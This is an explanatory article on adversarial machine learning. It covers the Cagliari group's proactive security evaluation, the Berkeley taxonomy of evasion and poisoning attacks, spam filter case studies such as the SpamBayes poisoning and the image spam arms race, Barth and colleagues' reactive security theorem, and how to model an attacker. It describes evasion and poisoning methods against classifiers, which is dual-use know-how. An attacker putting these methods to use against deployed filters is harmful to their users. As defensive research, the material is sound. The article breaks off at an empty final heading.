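# Proactive Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers and the Arms-Race View of Machine Learning Security

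## Pattern classifiers that face an attacker

Proactive security evaluation is a method for testing how well a machine-learning system performs when people try to mislead it. The designer simulates attacks on the system before putting it into service and measures how far its performance falls. Pattern-recognition researchers at the University of Cagliari, in Sardinia, developed the method between about 2008 and 2018, building on earlier work at the University of California, Berkeley.

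Pattern classifiers are programs that sort inputs into classes. In security work, the two classes are usually legitimate and malicious. A spam filter sorts emails, a network intrusion detector sorts traffic, and a biometric system decides whether a fingerprint or face belongs to the person who claims it. In all three cases, someone gains from the classifier's mistakes and can often change its inputs.

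### How a spam filter labels an email

A classifier works on a list of measurements, called features, that represent the input. A common choice for email is the "bag of words", which ignores word order. The designer fixes a vocabulary, and each feature x_i is 1 if word i occurs in the email and 0 otherwise.

The filter then computes a score from the features, the discriminant function g(x). In a linear classifier, which is the simplest kind, each word has a weight w_i and the score is a sum:

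g(x) = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_n·x_n + w_0

The constant w_0 is the bias. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) uses the convention that an email counts as legitimate if g(x) is below zero and as spam otherwise. Words typical of spam have positive weights, and words typical of legitimate email have negative ones.

A toy spam filter might have a weight of 1 for "free", 2 for "prize" and −1.5 for "meeting", with a bias of −0.5. An email containing "free" and "prize" scores 1 + 2 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer writes "pr1ze" instead, the feature for "prize" drops to 0 and the score falls to 0.5, which is still high enough to be blocked. If the spammer also adds "meeting", the score falls to −1 and the email reaches the inbox, although a human reader would hardly notice the changes.

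Real filters have the same structure on a larger scale. In a 2008 experiment, Biggio, Fumera and Roli ran the open-source filter SpamAssassin with all 619 of its rules (*Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*). Each rule that fires contributes a score, and the filter compares the total with a threshold of 5, which is equivalent to using a bias of −5 and a threshold of zero.

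The weights come from training data, which are past emails with a correct label attached to each. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, describe training as a search: out of some family of functions, the learning algorithm picks the one with the smallest total loss on the training data, the loss being a penalty for wrong answers. A small loss on those emails proves little by itself. A lookup table that stores every training email with its label makes no errors on them and has no answer for a new one. Designers therefore keep some labelled emails out of training and use them as test data. (In this literature "test time" also covers the period after deployment, when the filter handles live mail.)

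The two kinds of error that matter are false negatives, where the classifier lets a malicious input through, and false positives, where it blocks a legitimate one.

### The stationarity assumption

Accuracy on held-back emails predicts accuracy in use only if future emails resemble the old ones. Formally, this is the stationarity assumption that data met in use follow the same probability distribution as data collected at design time. Training depends on this assumption as much as testing does, because the algorithm can minimise the loss only on old emails and relies on stationarity for the classifier to work on new ones.

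The standard methods of performance evaluation make the same assumption. In k-fold cross-validation, the designer splits the collected data into k parts, trains on all but one, tests on the remaining part, and repeats this until each part has served once as the test set. The average result over the k rounds is the estimate of future performance. Bootstrapping estimates future performance from random samples drawn with replacement from the collected data. Both methods use only emails written before the filter existed, so repeating them never tests the filter on emails written to evade it.

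Two spam filters can perform equally well on collected data but differ in how easily a spammer can evade them. Suppose that "free", "prize", "winner" and "claim" all occur in every spam email in the collection and never in legitimate mail. Filter A has a weight of 4 on "prize" and ignores the other three words. Filter B has a weight of 1 on each of the four. Both have a bias of −1.5, so both give every spam email a score of 2.5 and every legitimate email −1.5, and both score perfectly in cross-validation. But a spammer can evade filter A by misspelling "prize", while evading filter B requires misspelling three of the four words. Because the filters give identical scores on the collected emails, the designer has to alter the emails as a spammer would to find this difference.

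Data also change without any attacker. The topics of ordinary mail shift over the years, for example, and researchers study such changes as concept drift. Biggio and colleagues treat drift and attacks separately because the evaluations have different aims. Designers evaluate drift to learn whether the classifier recovers quickly after a change, whereas they evaluate security to find the most relevant threats and counter them before deployment.

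One response to changing data is to keep retraining the classifier on the data it receives. This makes the classifier less dependent on stationarity, but it also lets outsiders add to the training data. Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that retraining gives an attacker the chance to influence how the classifier changes, and that the designer may find this hard to notice if the attacker works slowly.

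### Three ways to sort attacks

The 2006 Berkeley paper separates an intrusion, which targets a computer system, from an attack, which targets the learning system that guards it. In this literature, sending spam is not by itself an attack, but rewriting a message to get it past the spam filter is.

The same paper sorts attacks by influence, security violation and specificity. In *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues refined the scheme and gave a spam example for each main combination. The Cagliari group adopted the scheme as part of its attacker model, which describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do.

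Influence describes which data the attacker can control. In an exploratory attack, the attacker controls only the inputs to a trained classifier, like the spammer who wrote "pr1ze". Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, had studied this trick against linear spam filters from 2004 on. In a causative attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the classifier learns the wrong thing. Later papers mostly speak of evasion and poisoning attacks instead, but "evasion" is narrower than "exploratory". An attacker who queries a classifier only to find out what it has learned is carrying out an exploratory attack but is not evading anything.

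The second axis is the kind of harm. An integrity violation lets malicious inputs through as false negatives. The misspelled spam is one example, but an attacker can get the same result by poisoning. Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Before the campaign, the spammer sends the harmless message "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both messages contain the same words, so a bag-of-words filter turns them into the same feature vector and gives them the same score. If the filter retrains on the harmless message as legitimate mail, it becomes more likely to pass the advertisement. The attack fails if the retraining comes too late, and it works less well for messages full of words that strongly indicate spam.

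An availability violation makes a system unusable, usually because the classifier blocks legitimate inputs. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated one against SpamBayes, a widely used filter that keeps a spam score for every word. The attacker sends emails containing a very long list of ordinary words. Once SpamBayes has trained on these emails as spam, the words' spam scores rise and the filter starts blocking legitimate mail. Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless. A user who keeps losing legitimate mail is likely to switch the filter off, and then sees the attacker's advertisements.

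Availability attacks without poisoning also exist but are rarer. A spammer can put the victim's address in the "From" line of a large campaign, which fills the victim's inbox with bounce messages, vacation replies and angry answers. None of these is spam, so the filter correctly delivers them. Barreno and colleagues suspect that such attacks on the learning component are uncommon because an attacker who only wants to deny service, and has no access to training, has easier ways to do it.

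The Berkeley group later added a third kind of harm, the privacy violation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) defines it as using a classifier's responses to infer confidential information that went into its training. Biggio and colleagues give the example of a biometric system, where the attacker submits repeated queries, watches which ones the system accepts, and works towards a particular user's stored fingerprint or face. This can succeed even if the classifier mislabels nothing, which is part of why Huang and colleagues treat privacy separately from the other two violations.

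Specificity, the last axis, ranges from targeted to indiscriminate. The word-list attack on SpamBayes is indiscriminate because it affects any legitimate email. Nelson and colleagues also built a targeted version, called the focused attack, in which the attacker wants the victim to miss one particular email, such as a customer's order to a competitor. The attacker guesses some of the words that email will contain and puts only those words in the poisoned messages, with some padding to hide the purpose. In the experiments, the attack was highly effective with a small share of the training data, even when the attacker guessed each word of the target email correctly only half of the time.

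The axes are independent, so the 2010 version of the scheme yields eight classes of attack, and adding privacy brings the total to twelve. Huang and colleagues observe that the attacks spammers are known to use on deployed filters tend to be exploratory integrity attacks, which hide bad words or add good ones. The poisoning attacks on SpamBayes came from researchers, who found them more interesting to study. The taxonomy covers possible attacks, but a designer still has to judge which ones are likely.

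It also applies well beyond spam. Huang and colleagues describe a detector that learns a network's normal traffic pattern and raises an alarm when traffic departs far from it. An attacker who plans to flood one part of the network can add junk traffic there for weeks beforehand, so that the detector learns to treat big swings as normal. When the attacker increased the junk by 5% or 15% a week, the detector missed significantly more of the later floods within a few weeks. At 1% or 2% a week, the same result took many weeks, but with less risk of discovery. This is a poisoning attack with an integrity goal, of the slow kind the 2006 paper had warned about.

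### The researchers and their papers

Battista Biggio, Giorgio Fumera and Fabio Roli, all of the Department of Electrical and Electronic Engineering at Cagliari, wrote the core papers on security evaluation. Giorgio Giacinto and Igino Corona, also of Cagliari, co-authored related work. The group's closest partners were Pavel Laskov, Nedim Šrndić and Blaine Nelson in Tübingen, Germany. Nelson linked the group's work to the Berkeley tradition, because he had helped write the Berkeley taxonomy before moving to Tübingen.

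In 2007 NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, hosted an early workshop on the subject, *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*. The organisers wanted to find out whether applications such as spam filtering and intrusion detection shared problems, and whether machine learning could work well at all against an active opponent. The 2008 Cagliari paper on SpamAssassin cites the workshop as a sign of growing awareness of the issue in the field. It adopts an idea from the 2006 Berkeley paper, which is to vary the decision boundary at random so that an attacker cannot know exactly where it lies. Biggio, Fumera and Roli's *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems* (2009), also about classifiers that are hard to evade, again used SpamAssassin as its case study.

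Biggio was a visiting researcher in Tübingen in 2011. That October, *Understanding the risk factors of learning in adversarial environments*, by Nelson, Biggio and Laskov, appeared at the Chicago workshop where Huang and colleagues presented their extended taxonomy. The three also wrote a 2012 paper on poisoning support vector machines, a popular type of classifier. In 2013 a larger team from Cagliari and Tübingen published an evasion attack on nonlinear classifiers.

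Twenty-nine people met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer-science retreat in Germany, from 9 to 14 September 2012 for *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security*. Roli and Laskov organised the meeting with Anthony Joseph and Doug Tygar of Berkeley. Participants reported a general unease about using machine learning in security products, and they agreed that the field lacked both a proper definition of security for learning algorithms and benchmarks to measure it.

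The framework paper by Biggio, Fumera and Roli, published online in 2013 and in print in April 2014, addresses that gap. Many researchers had simulated attacks before, but most used an ad hoc procedure for a single application, classifier and attack. The paper offers a general procedure and applies it to spam filtering, biometric authentication and network intrusion detection.

A few years later, the group reviewed the whole field in *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), which *Pattern Recognition* published in 2018. Biggio and Roli trace research on attacks against machine learning back to 2004. They object to the growing number of papers that date it from 2014, when computer vision researchers began to report that tiny changes to an image could fool deep neural networks.

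## Reactive and proactive arms races

Designers of spam filters and malware detectors had been responding to attackers for years before anyone proposed a general method for simulating attacks. Biggio and colleagues describe this history as an arms race, and their framework paper draws it as two cycles, one reactive and one proactive. Designers are usually in the reactive arms race, and the paper recommends that they also run a proactive one before deployment.

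| Step | Reactive arms race | Proactive arms race |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker analyses the system | The designer models the attacker |
| 2 | The attacker devises an attack and carries it out | The designer simulates the attack |
| 3 | The designer analyses the attack | The designer measures the attack's effect |
| 4 | The designer retrains the classifier or adds features | The designer develops a countermeasure if the effect is large enough to matter |

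*Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) illustrates the reactive cycle with a spammer who writes "che4p" for "cheap". The designer collects the new emails and retrains the filter, which then gives "che4p" a positive weight, and the spammer looks for another spelling. Retraining is enough here because a bag-of-words filter can always add a new word as a feature. If the spammer does something that no feature measures, the designer must also add features.

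In the proactive cycle, the designer tests the filter against simulated attacks before deploying it. The designer decides what a spammer would want, know and be able to change, alters some test emails to match, and counts how many get through. If many do, the designer changes the filter and repeats the test on the new version, which may have weaknesses of its own. Biggio and colleagues call this a "what-if analysis". Their framework covers the steps up to measuring the effect of the attack and treats the design of countermeasures as a separate problem.

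### Image spam

The group's main example of a reactive arms race is image spam, which researchers at Cagliari studied while it was spreading. Early spam filters looked for keywords in an email's subject and body. As spammers learned to disguise their wording, designers turned to more complex techniques, including trained text classifiers. According to Biggio and Roli, spammers began evading text analysis in 2005 by putting the message in an attached picture. Most email programs displayed the picture automatically, so the recipient saw the advertisement, but the filter analyzed only the subject and body. Spammers often filled those with unrelated text to mislead the classifier.

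The trick spread quickly. Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006), in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, found attached images in 4% of about 21,000 spam emails they received between October 2004 and August 2005. The share was 25% between April and August 2006.

Designers responded with signatures and character recognition. A signature is a short code computed from an image, and the filter compares it with the codes of known spam images. This is fast, but it generalises very poorly to images that are similar but not identical. Spammers exploited this weakness by randomly modifying each image, as *A survey and experimental evaluation of image spam filtering techniques* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2011) describes.

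Character recognition software turns the text in a picture into ordinary text, which the filter can then classify. When Fumera and colleagues tried this, the share of image spam that their classifier missed fell by up to about half. Recognition errors hardly mattered, since the classifier did about as well with the software's output as with text that a person had copied from the images. But the images in their collection were clean. Fumera and colleagues noted that spammers were not yet obscuring text in images, and judged the problem "not of immediate concern". They expected spammers to start doing so in time, using uneven backgrounds and the kind of distortion found in CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. They also argued that phishing emails could not obscure their text much, because they have to look like mail from a reputable sender.

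Spam that the group collected between July 2006 and February 2007 already included many images with obscured text. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007), in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, measured how well the new trick worked. They tested a SpamAssassin module that searches the recognised text for keywords and adds 3 points to the email's score if it finds one, against the filter's usual threshold of 5. They wrote a program that imitated three techniques from real spam:

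- giving the text and background random colours
- shifting letters up and down over coloured shapes
- cutting through the letters with thin lines in the background colour.

The program could apply each technique at any degree from 0% to 100%, and people could still read the text even at 100%. The researchers then replaced the original images in 1,779 real spam emails with the generated ones.

With clean images, the module caught every email. At full strength, it caught none of the emails with random colours or cut letters, and about two-thirds of those with shifted letters. Random colours were effective even at low strength, but cutting the letters made a large difference only above 80%. SpamAssassin as a whole did much better. In its strongest configuration, it still caught 75% to 90% of the emails at full strength because its other rules detected other signs of spam. The pattern was similar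 on the real images, where the filter caught over 80% of image spam without the module and only about 6% more with it.

The experiment changed only the image and kept the original spam's body text, headers and sending addresses, so the 75–90% figure applies to a spammer who does not adapt those too. The three techniques came from spam already in circulation, so the study belongs to the third step of the reactive cycle, even though its images were simulated.

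Designers next trained classifiers on visual features, which do not depend on reading the text. Dredze, Gevaryahu and Elias-Bachrach (2007) used simple image properties that are quick to compute, and reported accuracy between 90% and 99% on real data. The Cagliari group looked for obscured text, treating the noise that defeats character recognition as evidence of spam.

Image spam then declined from a peak of nearly 52% of all spam in January 2007 to 14.5% in June, according to *The State of Spam* (2007), a monthly report from the security company Symantec. It fell to 8% in July, while the share of spam in all email stayed about the same, according to SC Magazine's *Symantec says spam attachments up, image spam down*. Spammers had switched to other ways of delivering their messages. Symantec observed more emails that linked to an image instead of attaching it. Spam in PDF files peaked at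 nearly 20% of all spam and fell below 1% by the end of August, according to eWeek's *Spam and the Housing Bust*.

Roli and colleagues call the cause of the decline debatable. The new filters may have deterred spammers, or images may have required too many resources to generate and send. The move to links fits either explanation, since a link takes fewer resources to send than an image and prevents the filter from analyzing the image.

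### Where a designer could have moved first

The clearest missed opportunity was to simulate the noise before attackers used it. In 2006, Fumera and colleagues described the coming attack and its likely form, and CAPTCHAs supplied examples of text that people can read but software often cannot. The researchers had in effect modelled the attacker but did not simulate the attack, partly because there was no established way to study how recognition errors affect a text classifier. The 2007 image generator used only random colours, shapes, shifts and lines, so a designer could have written it a year earlier and learned that a keyword module's output might fall to zero.

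Designers could have tested signatures even more easily, by changing a few pixels at random and recomputing the signature. It is harder to judge whether they could have anticipated the original move from text to pictures. A designer in 2004 could have asked what else an email can carry besides text, but the answer is more obvious in hindsight. By early 2007 the question was much easier to answer, because spammers had already switched from text to pictures and PDF files were a plausible next choice.

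### Security by design and the claim of delay

The result of a simulation depends on how much the simulated attacker knows. Security by obscurity relies on the attacker not finding out certain details of the system, whereas security by design means the system should remain secure even if the attacker does.

SpamAssassin illustrates the difference. It is open source, so a spammer can read the rules and default scores and test emails on a private copy. But users can change the scores and train the text classifier on their own mail, which a spammer cannot download. A designer who tests only against spammers who don't know those settings is relying on obscurity.

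Roli and colleagues recommend simulating an attacker with perfect knowledge. This gives a lower bound on the classifier's performance under that kind of attack, since an attacker who knows less should do no better. Simulating an attacker with limited knowledge is more realistic, but the result holds only until attackers learn what the designer assumed was secret. They advise designers to justify every assumption of secrecy, and often assume that the attacker knows at least the features and the learning algorithm.

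Biggio and Roli list several obscurity measures among the proactive defences, such as denying outsiders access to the training data or randomising the classifier's output, but they warn that these do not always help.

Biggio and colleagues claim a limited benefit for security by design. They write in the framework paper that it typically "improves security by delaying each step" of the reactive arms race, which still continues after deployment. An attacker needs more time, skill and resources to find a remaining weakness in a system that has already been tested against simulated attacks, so the system should stay useful for longer and need less frequent attention.

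This argument is about effort and expense, and the paper's experiments support it only indirectly. They measure how much performance a classifier loses at a given attack strength. Evasion is presumably harder when a spammer has to change three words instead of one, but the experiments did not record how much time or money real spammers spent. Even if the claim is true, the designer might have done better to spend the same effort on responding faster.

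### A formal case for reacting

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2012) uses a mathematical model to challenge the conventional wisdom that proactive security is always superior. In the model, a defender who only reacts can do almost as well as one who planned ahead, provided that the defender learns from all past attacks instead of responding only to the latest. Most of the team worked at Berkeley, and Rubinstein later helped write the 2011 extension of the Berkeley taxonomy.

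The defender in the model is a company's head of security, who has a fixed budget B. The company's systems form a graph. Each node is a state, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each edge is a step by which the attacker gets from one state to another. An attack is a path through the graph from a fixed starting node. The attacker collects a reward at every node on the path and pays a cost on every edge:

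cost of an attack = sum of d(e)/w(e) over the edges e on the path

Here d(e) is the part of the budget that the defender spends on edge e, and w(e) is the edge's "attack surface", a measure of how hard it is to defend. Barth and colleagues compare this to walling off a hallway, where a wider hallway takes more bricks to reach the same height. Spending more on an edge raises the attacker's cost of crossing it but never closes it. The defender tries to limit either the attacker's profit, which is reward minus cost, or the attacker's return, which is reward divided by cost.

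In one of their examples, a web server stands in front of a more valuable database. If the defender splits the budget equally between the two, the attacker's return is at most 1. Protecting only the web server lets the return rise to 5. Protecting only the database lets the attacker take the web server at no cost, so the return has no upper limit.

The game lasts T rounds. In each round the defender divides the budget, the attacker sees the division and chooses an attack, and the defender then learns which edges the attacker used. Showing the attacker the division follows the same principle as the perfect-knowledge setting at Cagliari. The proactive defender knows the whole graph from the start but must choose one division and keep it. The reactive defender starts with no knowledge of the graph, spends nothing on an edge until an attacker has used it, and never learns the rewards.

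After each attack, the reactive defender gives every known edge a weight of (1/β)^(n/w(e)) and divides the budget in proportion to the weights. Here n is the number of attacks that have used the edge, w(e) is the edge's attack surface, and β is a number between 0 and 1. For example, if edges A and B each have an attack surface of 1 and β is 0.8, then after three attacks on A and one on B, the weights are about 1.95 and 1.25, so A gets 61% of the budget and B gets 39%. A very small β would put almost the whole budget on one edge, which is the kind of overreaction the authors warn against. In the full algorithm, β moves closer to 1 as attacks accumulate, so each new attack shifts less money.

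The main theorem compares the attacker's average profit per round against the two defenders. For any sequence of attacks and any fixed division of the budget, including the one that turns out best in hindsight,

profit against the reactive defender − profit against the fixed defence ≤ B·√(log|E| / 2T) + B·(log|E| + m)/T

where |E| is the number of edges and m is the average of 1/w(e). Both terms shrink towards zero as the game goes on. With 100 edges that all have an attack surface of 1, the gap is at most about 21% of the budget after 100 rounds and about 5% after 1,000.

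Barth and colleagues prove a similar result for the attacker's return. If the game lasts long enough, this return ends up within any chosen margin of the return against the best fixed defence. With 100 edges, and a single edge of attack surface 1 leading out of the starting node, their formula guarantees a margin of 10% only after about 47,000 rounds. That is the worst case, and the defender may reach that margin much sooner.

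They also show that the fixed defence is a fair benchmark for reactive strategies. If the attacker tosses a coin each round to choose between two equal edges, past attacks don't help predict the next one. A defender who knew in advance which edge would be attacked more often would do slightly better with a fixed defence than any reactive strategy could.

A reactive defender can also do much better than a proactive one that has misjudged the attacker. Suppose a company has n targets that look alike, and only one is worth attacking. A proactive defender who does not know which one has to spread the budget evenly, which gives the attacker n times the return they would get against the best defence. A reactive defender finds the valuable target by watching where the attacks go.

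### How far the result applies to classifiers

Barth and colleagues state two main conditions. No single attack can be catastrophic, because the defender needs later rounds to use what an attack has revealed. The budget must also be liquid, meaning the defender can move it without loss. The defender must also be able to observe past attacks.

A spam filter meets the first condition, since one missed advertisement does little harm. A fingerprint reader that guards something irreplaceable may not.

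In the model, a defender can start protecting a newly discovered edge in the next round. This liquidity holds for some of a filter's defences. Retraining shifts weight from one word to another quickly and with little effort, which is enough to deal with "che4p". Image spam, however, required new software, first for character recognition and then for visual features, and the share of image spam kept rising while designers built it.

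The condition about observing attacks fails when an attacker poisons the training data. The model assumes that the defender recognises every attack as an attack, but the harmless "watch" message in Barreno and colleagues' example works because the filter learns from it as legitimate mail. The model covers decoys, since the theorem holds for any sequence of attacks and the attacker pays for each one.

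The theorem's proactive defender also differs from the one the Cagliari group has in mind. It fixes a plan and sticks to it, though Barth and colleagues report that their results stay much the same if it may revise the plan a fixed number of times. The Cagliari papers recommend planning ahead and then also learning from attacks, a combination that Barth and colleagues do not analyse.

So the theorem refutes the view that planning ahead is always better, but not the claim about delay. In the model, the first attack on any edge costs the attacker nothing on that edge, and simulating attacks beforehand could raise that cost. The model suggests that the gain may be small, because a defender who protects every conceivable edge has very little budget for each. Compared with a similar learner who knew every edge from the start, the reactive defender loses at most B·m over the whole game, which is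 one round's budget if every attack surface is 1. For a designer at Cagliari, this favors simulating the most likely attacks over trying to counter all of them.

### Reactive measures

The Cagliari group had never proposed to give up reacting. Roli and colleagues presented simulation in 2013 as a complement to the reactive arms race, and Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Pattern recognition systems under attack*, a journal article with almost the same title, argued for using the two together. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli go further. Citing Barth and colleagues, they accept that in some applications reactive strategies may be more convenient and effective than purely proactive ones. They recommend several measures:

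- **Honeypots and shared reports.** A honeypot is an online service that its operators leave vulnerable on purpose in order to collect new spam and malware. Together with collaboration between defenders, it shortens the time before a designer sees a new attack.
- **Frequent retraining.** The designer retrains the classifier on newly collected data that include the latest attacks, and adds features or separate attack detectors where retraining is not enough.
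- **Drift detection.** Software monitors whether incoming data have started to differ from the training data, which lets the designer automate part of the response.
- **Human checks.** Experts verify the classifier's decisions. Biggio and Roli regard the best way of involving people as an open question.

Barth and colleagues give security managers similar advice. They recommend monitoring tools that detect and analyse real attacks, and a testing lab that lets the company release patches quickly.

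These measures correspond to the conditions of the theorem. Honeypots and human checks help the defender observe attacks correctly, and fast retraining makes the defence more liquid. Human checks matter most where the classifier retrains on its own input, because an expert may notice a poisoned email that the filter has accepted as legitimate. The designer can also use observed attacks to correct the model of the attacker, who may not behave as the simulation assumed.

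### Attacks that nobody has imagined

A designer can simulate only attacks that someone has thought of. Roli and colleagues conceded in 2013 that the proactive approach does not account for "unknown or changing aspects" of the attacker. Biggio and Roli make the same point with a phrase from Donald Rumsfeld, a former US defence secretary. A model of the attacker covers "known unknowns", such as how many words a spammer will misspell. It does not cover "unknown unknowns", which are attacks the designer cannot describe. Biggio and Roli consider these the real threat in many security problems. Their example is the zero-day attack, which exploits a flaw the defenders have not discovered.

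Image spam included both known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Noise in the images was a known unknown by 2006, because Fumera and colleagues had described it in print. Spammers' earlier move from text to images was probably an unknown unknown for most designers of text filters, and simulating misspellings would not have prepared them for it.

Designers can try to widen the range of attacks they consider. Roli and colleagues ended their 2013 paper by forecasting that attackers might next target biometric systems that recognise people by voice or gait, face recognition in video surveillance, and clustering, in which a program groups data without labels. Each forecast extended attacks that people had already tried in early demonstrations or existing projects, such as the use of make-up and hairstyles to defeat face recognition.

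To handle attacks that designers have not anticipated, Biggio and Roli propose that classifiers detect inputs unlike anything in their training data and, where necessary, refer them to a person for a decision. They also suggest tools that explain a classifier's decisions, so a designer can examine how it behaves on such inputs and judge whether to trust it. In 2018 they still described the problem as a primary open issue for the field.

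## Modelling the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability

In the proactive arms race, the designer starts by describing the attacker. Without this description, nobody can say whether a filter is secure, because most filters look secure against a spammer who changes nothing, and none can stop a spammer who knows every detail of the filter and can rewrite an email completely. Biggio and colleagues therefore ask the designer to write down what the attacker wants, knows about the classifier, and can change. They also assume that the attacker is rational and will choose the attack that best serves the goal within those limits, so the designer can work out the attack instead of guessing it.

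### Laskov and Kloft's framework

Pavel Laskov and Marius Kloft had published a similar scheme a few years earlier. Laskov and Kloft (2009), in *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning*, proposed to specify the learning model and the attacker's constraints, compute the best attack, and derive an upper limit on the harm it can do. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, set the method out in four steps:

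1. Define the learning process and the attack formally, including the attacker's goal and knowledge.
2. State the attacker's constraints, such as the share of network traffic they control.
3. Find the attacker's best policy, by proof or by numerical optimisation.
4. Calculate how much the attacker can gain with that policy.

The worked example is a poisoning attack on a simple detector of unusual network traffic. The detector keeps the average of the data points it has seen, called the centroid, and raises an alarm for any point further than r from it. It treats new traffic as normal and uses it to update the centroid. The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious point A that lies outside this radius, and can send new points but can't alter old ones. Their best single move is to send a point at distance r from the centroid, on the straight line towards A. The detector barely accepts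 this point, and the centroid shifts a little towards A.

How many points the attacker needs depends on the detector's memory. In the simplest version with a fixed memory of n points, a new point x moves the centroid by (x − c)/n, so each attack point moves it by r/n. Suppose n is 1,000 and A lies six radii from the centroid. The centroid has to move five radii, which takes 5,000 attack points. If the detector instead keeps every point, each new one moves the centroid less than the one before, and the same shift takes about 147,000 points. Nelson and Joseph had earlier studied only this second case and reached a reassuring conclusion, because the number of points grows exponentially with the shift. Kloft and Laskov showed that with a fixed memory it grows only linearly.

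These figures assume that the attacker sends all the traffic. If the attacker controls only a limited fraction, ordinary traffic keeps pulling the centroid back. Kloft and Laskov prove a strict upper limit on how far the attacker can move it in that case. Their experiments on real web traffic and real exploits agreed closely with the calculated limits.

Kloft and Laskov believed that security required this kind of proof and that experiments could not establish it, because security concerns events that might happen, not only those that happen on average. Biggio and colleagues adopted their idea of writing the attacker's goal as a function to optimise, and credit them for it, but simulate attacks instead of proving limits. A proof needs a complete mathematical model of the problem and of the attacker's behaviour, which may be very hard to build for a real application. Simulation needs much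 less, but its results depend on the data and attacks that the designer used.

The framework from Biggio and colleagues also offers one set of questions for any classifier, whereas Kloft and Laskov held that a useful analysis has to address a specific attack on a specific algorithm. Biggio and colleagues tied the attacker's goal to the Berkeley taxonomy and broke the attacker's knowledge into parts, which earlier authors had discussed only loosely.

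### Goal

The designer models the attacker's goal as an objective function that scores every possible attack. The attacker prefers the attack with the best score. To choose the function, the designer decides which security violation the attacker wants (integrity, availability or privacy) and how specific the attack is, from targeted to indiscriminate.

For an indiscriminate integrity violation, the function may be the fraction of malicious inputs that the classifier labels as legitimate. For a targeted privacy violation, the attacker may want to obtain one particular user's stored fingerprint with as few queries as possible, so the function has to reward the information gained and penalise queries.

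Any such function is a proxy for the attacker's real aim. A spammer wants sales, and the fraction of spam that gets through is a rough measure of those. In their spam example, Biggio and colleagues use an even less direct measure, with the attacker minimizing each email's score g(x). The score is easy to calculate, and the lower it is, the more confidently the filter classifies the email as legitimate.

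### Knowledge

The 2014 framework lists five things that an attacker may or may not know:

- the training data
- the feature set, such as the vocabulary of a spam filter
- the learning algorithm and the kind of function it produces, for example a linear one
- the trained parameters, such as the weight of each word and the threshold
- feedback from the classifier, such as the labels it gives to emails the attacker sends as a test.

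These parts overlap. A spammer who knows the features, the weights and the threshold can calculate any email's score, so he gains nothing from the training data or the feedback. The training data matter much more for a poisoning attack, because the effect of one added example depends on all the others.

Kloft and Laskov followed Kerckhoffs's principle, cryptography's version of security by design, and assumed that the attacker knows the algorithm. They also assumed that the attacker knows the trained model precisely, because anyone who can listen to the same network traffic as the detector can collect nearly the same data and train nearly the same model. Hiding the parameters therefore achieves little if outsiders can see the data used to learn them.

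### Capability

Capability is the attacker's control over the data. The first of its several parts is influence, which is whether the attacker can alter the training data or only the inputs to a trained classifier.

An attacker may also change the class proportions, or "class priors", which are the shares of legitimate and malicious examples in the data. Injecting malicious examples into a training set changes these shares, but a spammer who only rewords existing emails does not change them.

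The designer must also state how many examples of each class the attacker controls, and which ones. Spammers typically control all of their own emails and no one else's.

The last part is which features the attacker can change and by how much. The application sets many of these limits. Malicious software has to keep working after the attacker modifies it, so a common trick is to add code that the computer never runs. If the features count how often certain instructions occur, this trick can raise the counts but not lower them. Some features also change together. If a spammer adds ten words to an email, a feature that measures its length changes too.

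This description usually includes a number, such as the most words a spammer may alter per email. This number is the attack strength, and the designer repeats the evaluation with increasing values of it.

### From the description to the best attack

Once the designer has fixed all three parts, finding the attack becomes an optimisation problem. For a linear spam filter and a spammer with perfect knowledge, the problem is to choose the altered email x′ that

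minimises w_1·x′_1 + … + w_n·x′_n, with at most n_max words changed.

The spammer solves this by ranking the words by the absolute value of their weights and working down the list. They disguise each positive-weight word that is in the email and add each negative-weight word that is missing, until they have made n_max changes.

The spammer who faced the toy filter followed this order, first disguising "prize" and then adding "meeting", which brought the score to −1 and got the email through. If allowed a third change, they would also disguise "free" and reach −2, although −1 was enough. Under the formula, the attacker uses every allowed change, which makes this a maximum-confidence attack. The extra margin helps an attacker whose knowledge of the weights is slightly wrong.

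Biggio and Roli later wrote the problem in a form that covers other attacks as well:

D_c* ∈ arg max A(D_c′, θ), where D_c′ ranges over Φ(D_c)

- **D_c** is the set of examples the attacker starts with, such as a batch of spam emails.
- **Φ(D_c)** is the set of all versions of those examples that the attacker is able to produce. It expresses capability.
- **D_c′** is one of those versions.
- **θ** (theta) is what the attacker knows about the classifier.
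- **A(D_c′, θ)** is the objective function. It expresses the goal as a single number, which is higher for a more effective attack.
- **arg max** means "the choice that makes this number largest". The sign ∈ ("is one of") allows for ties.
- **D_c*** is the resulting best attack.

In the spam example, D_c is a single email, Φ contains every version of that email with at most n_max changed words, and A is −g(x′), because the spammer wants a low score.

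Poisoning fits the same formula, but A is harder to calculate. The attacker adds the examples D_c′ to the training data, the learning algorithm trains on the mixture, and A is the loss of the resulting classifier on clean data. Evaluating each candidate attack therefore requires a complete training run. Because training is itself an optimisation problem, poisoning is a bilevel problem. Biggio and Roli note that solving it takes far more computation than evasion, because the attacker has to keep retraining the classifier while adjusting the poisoned examples.

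### What changed between 2014 and 2018

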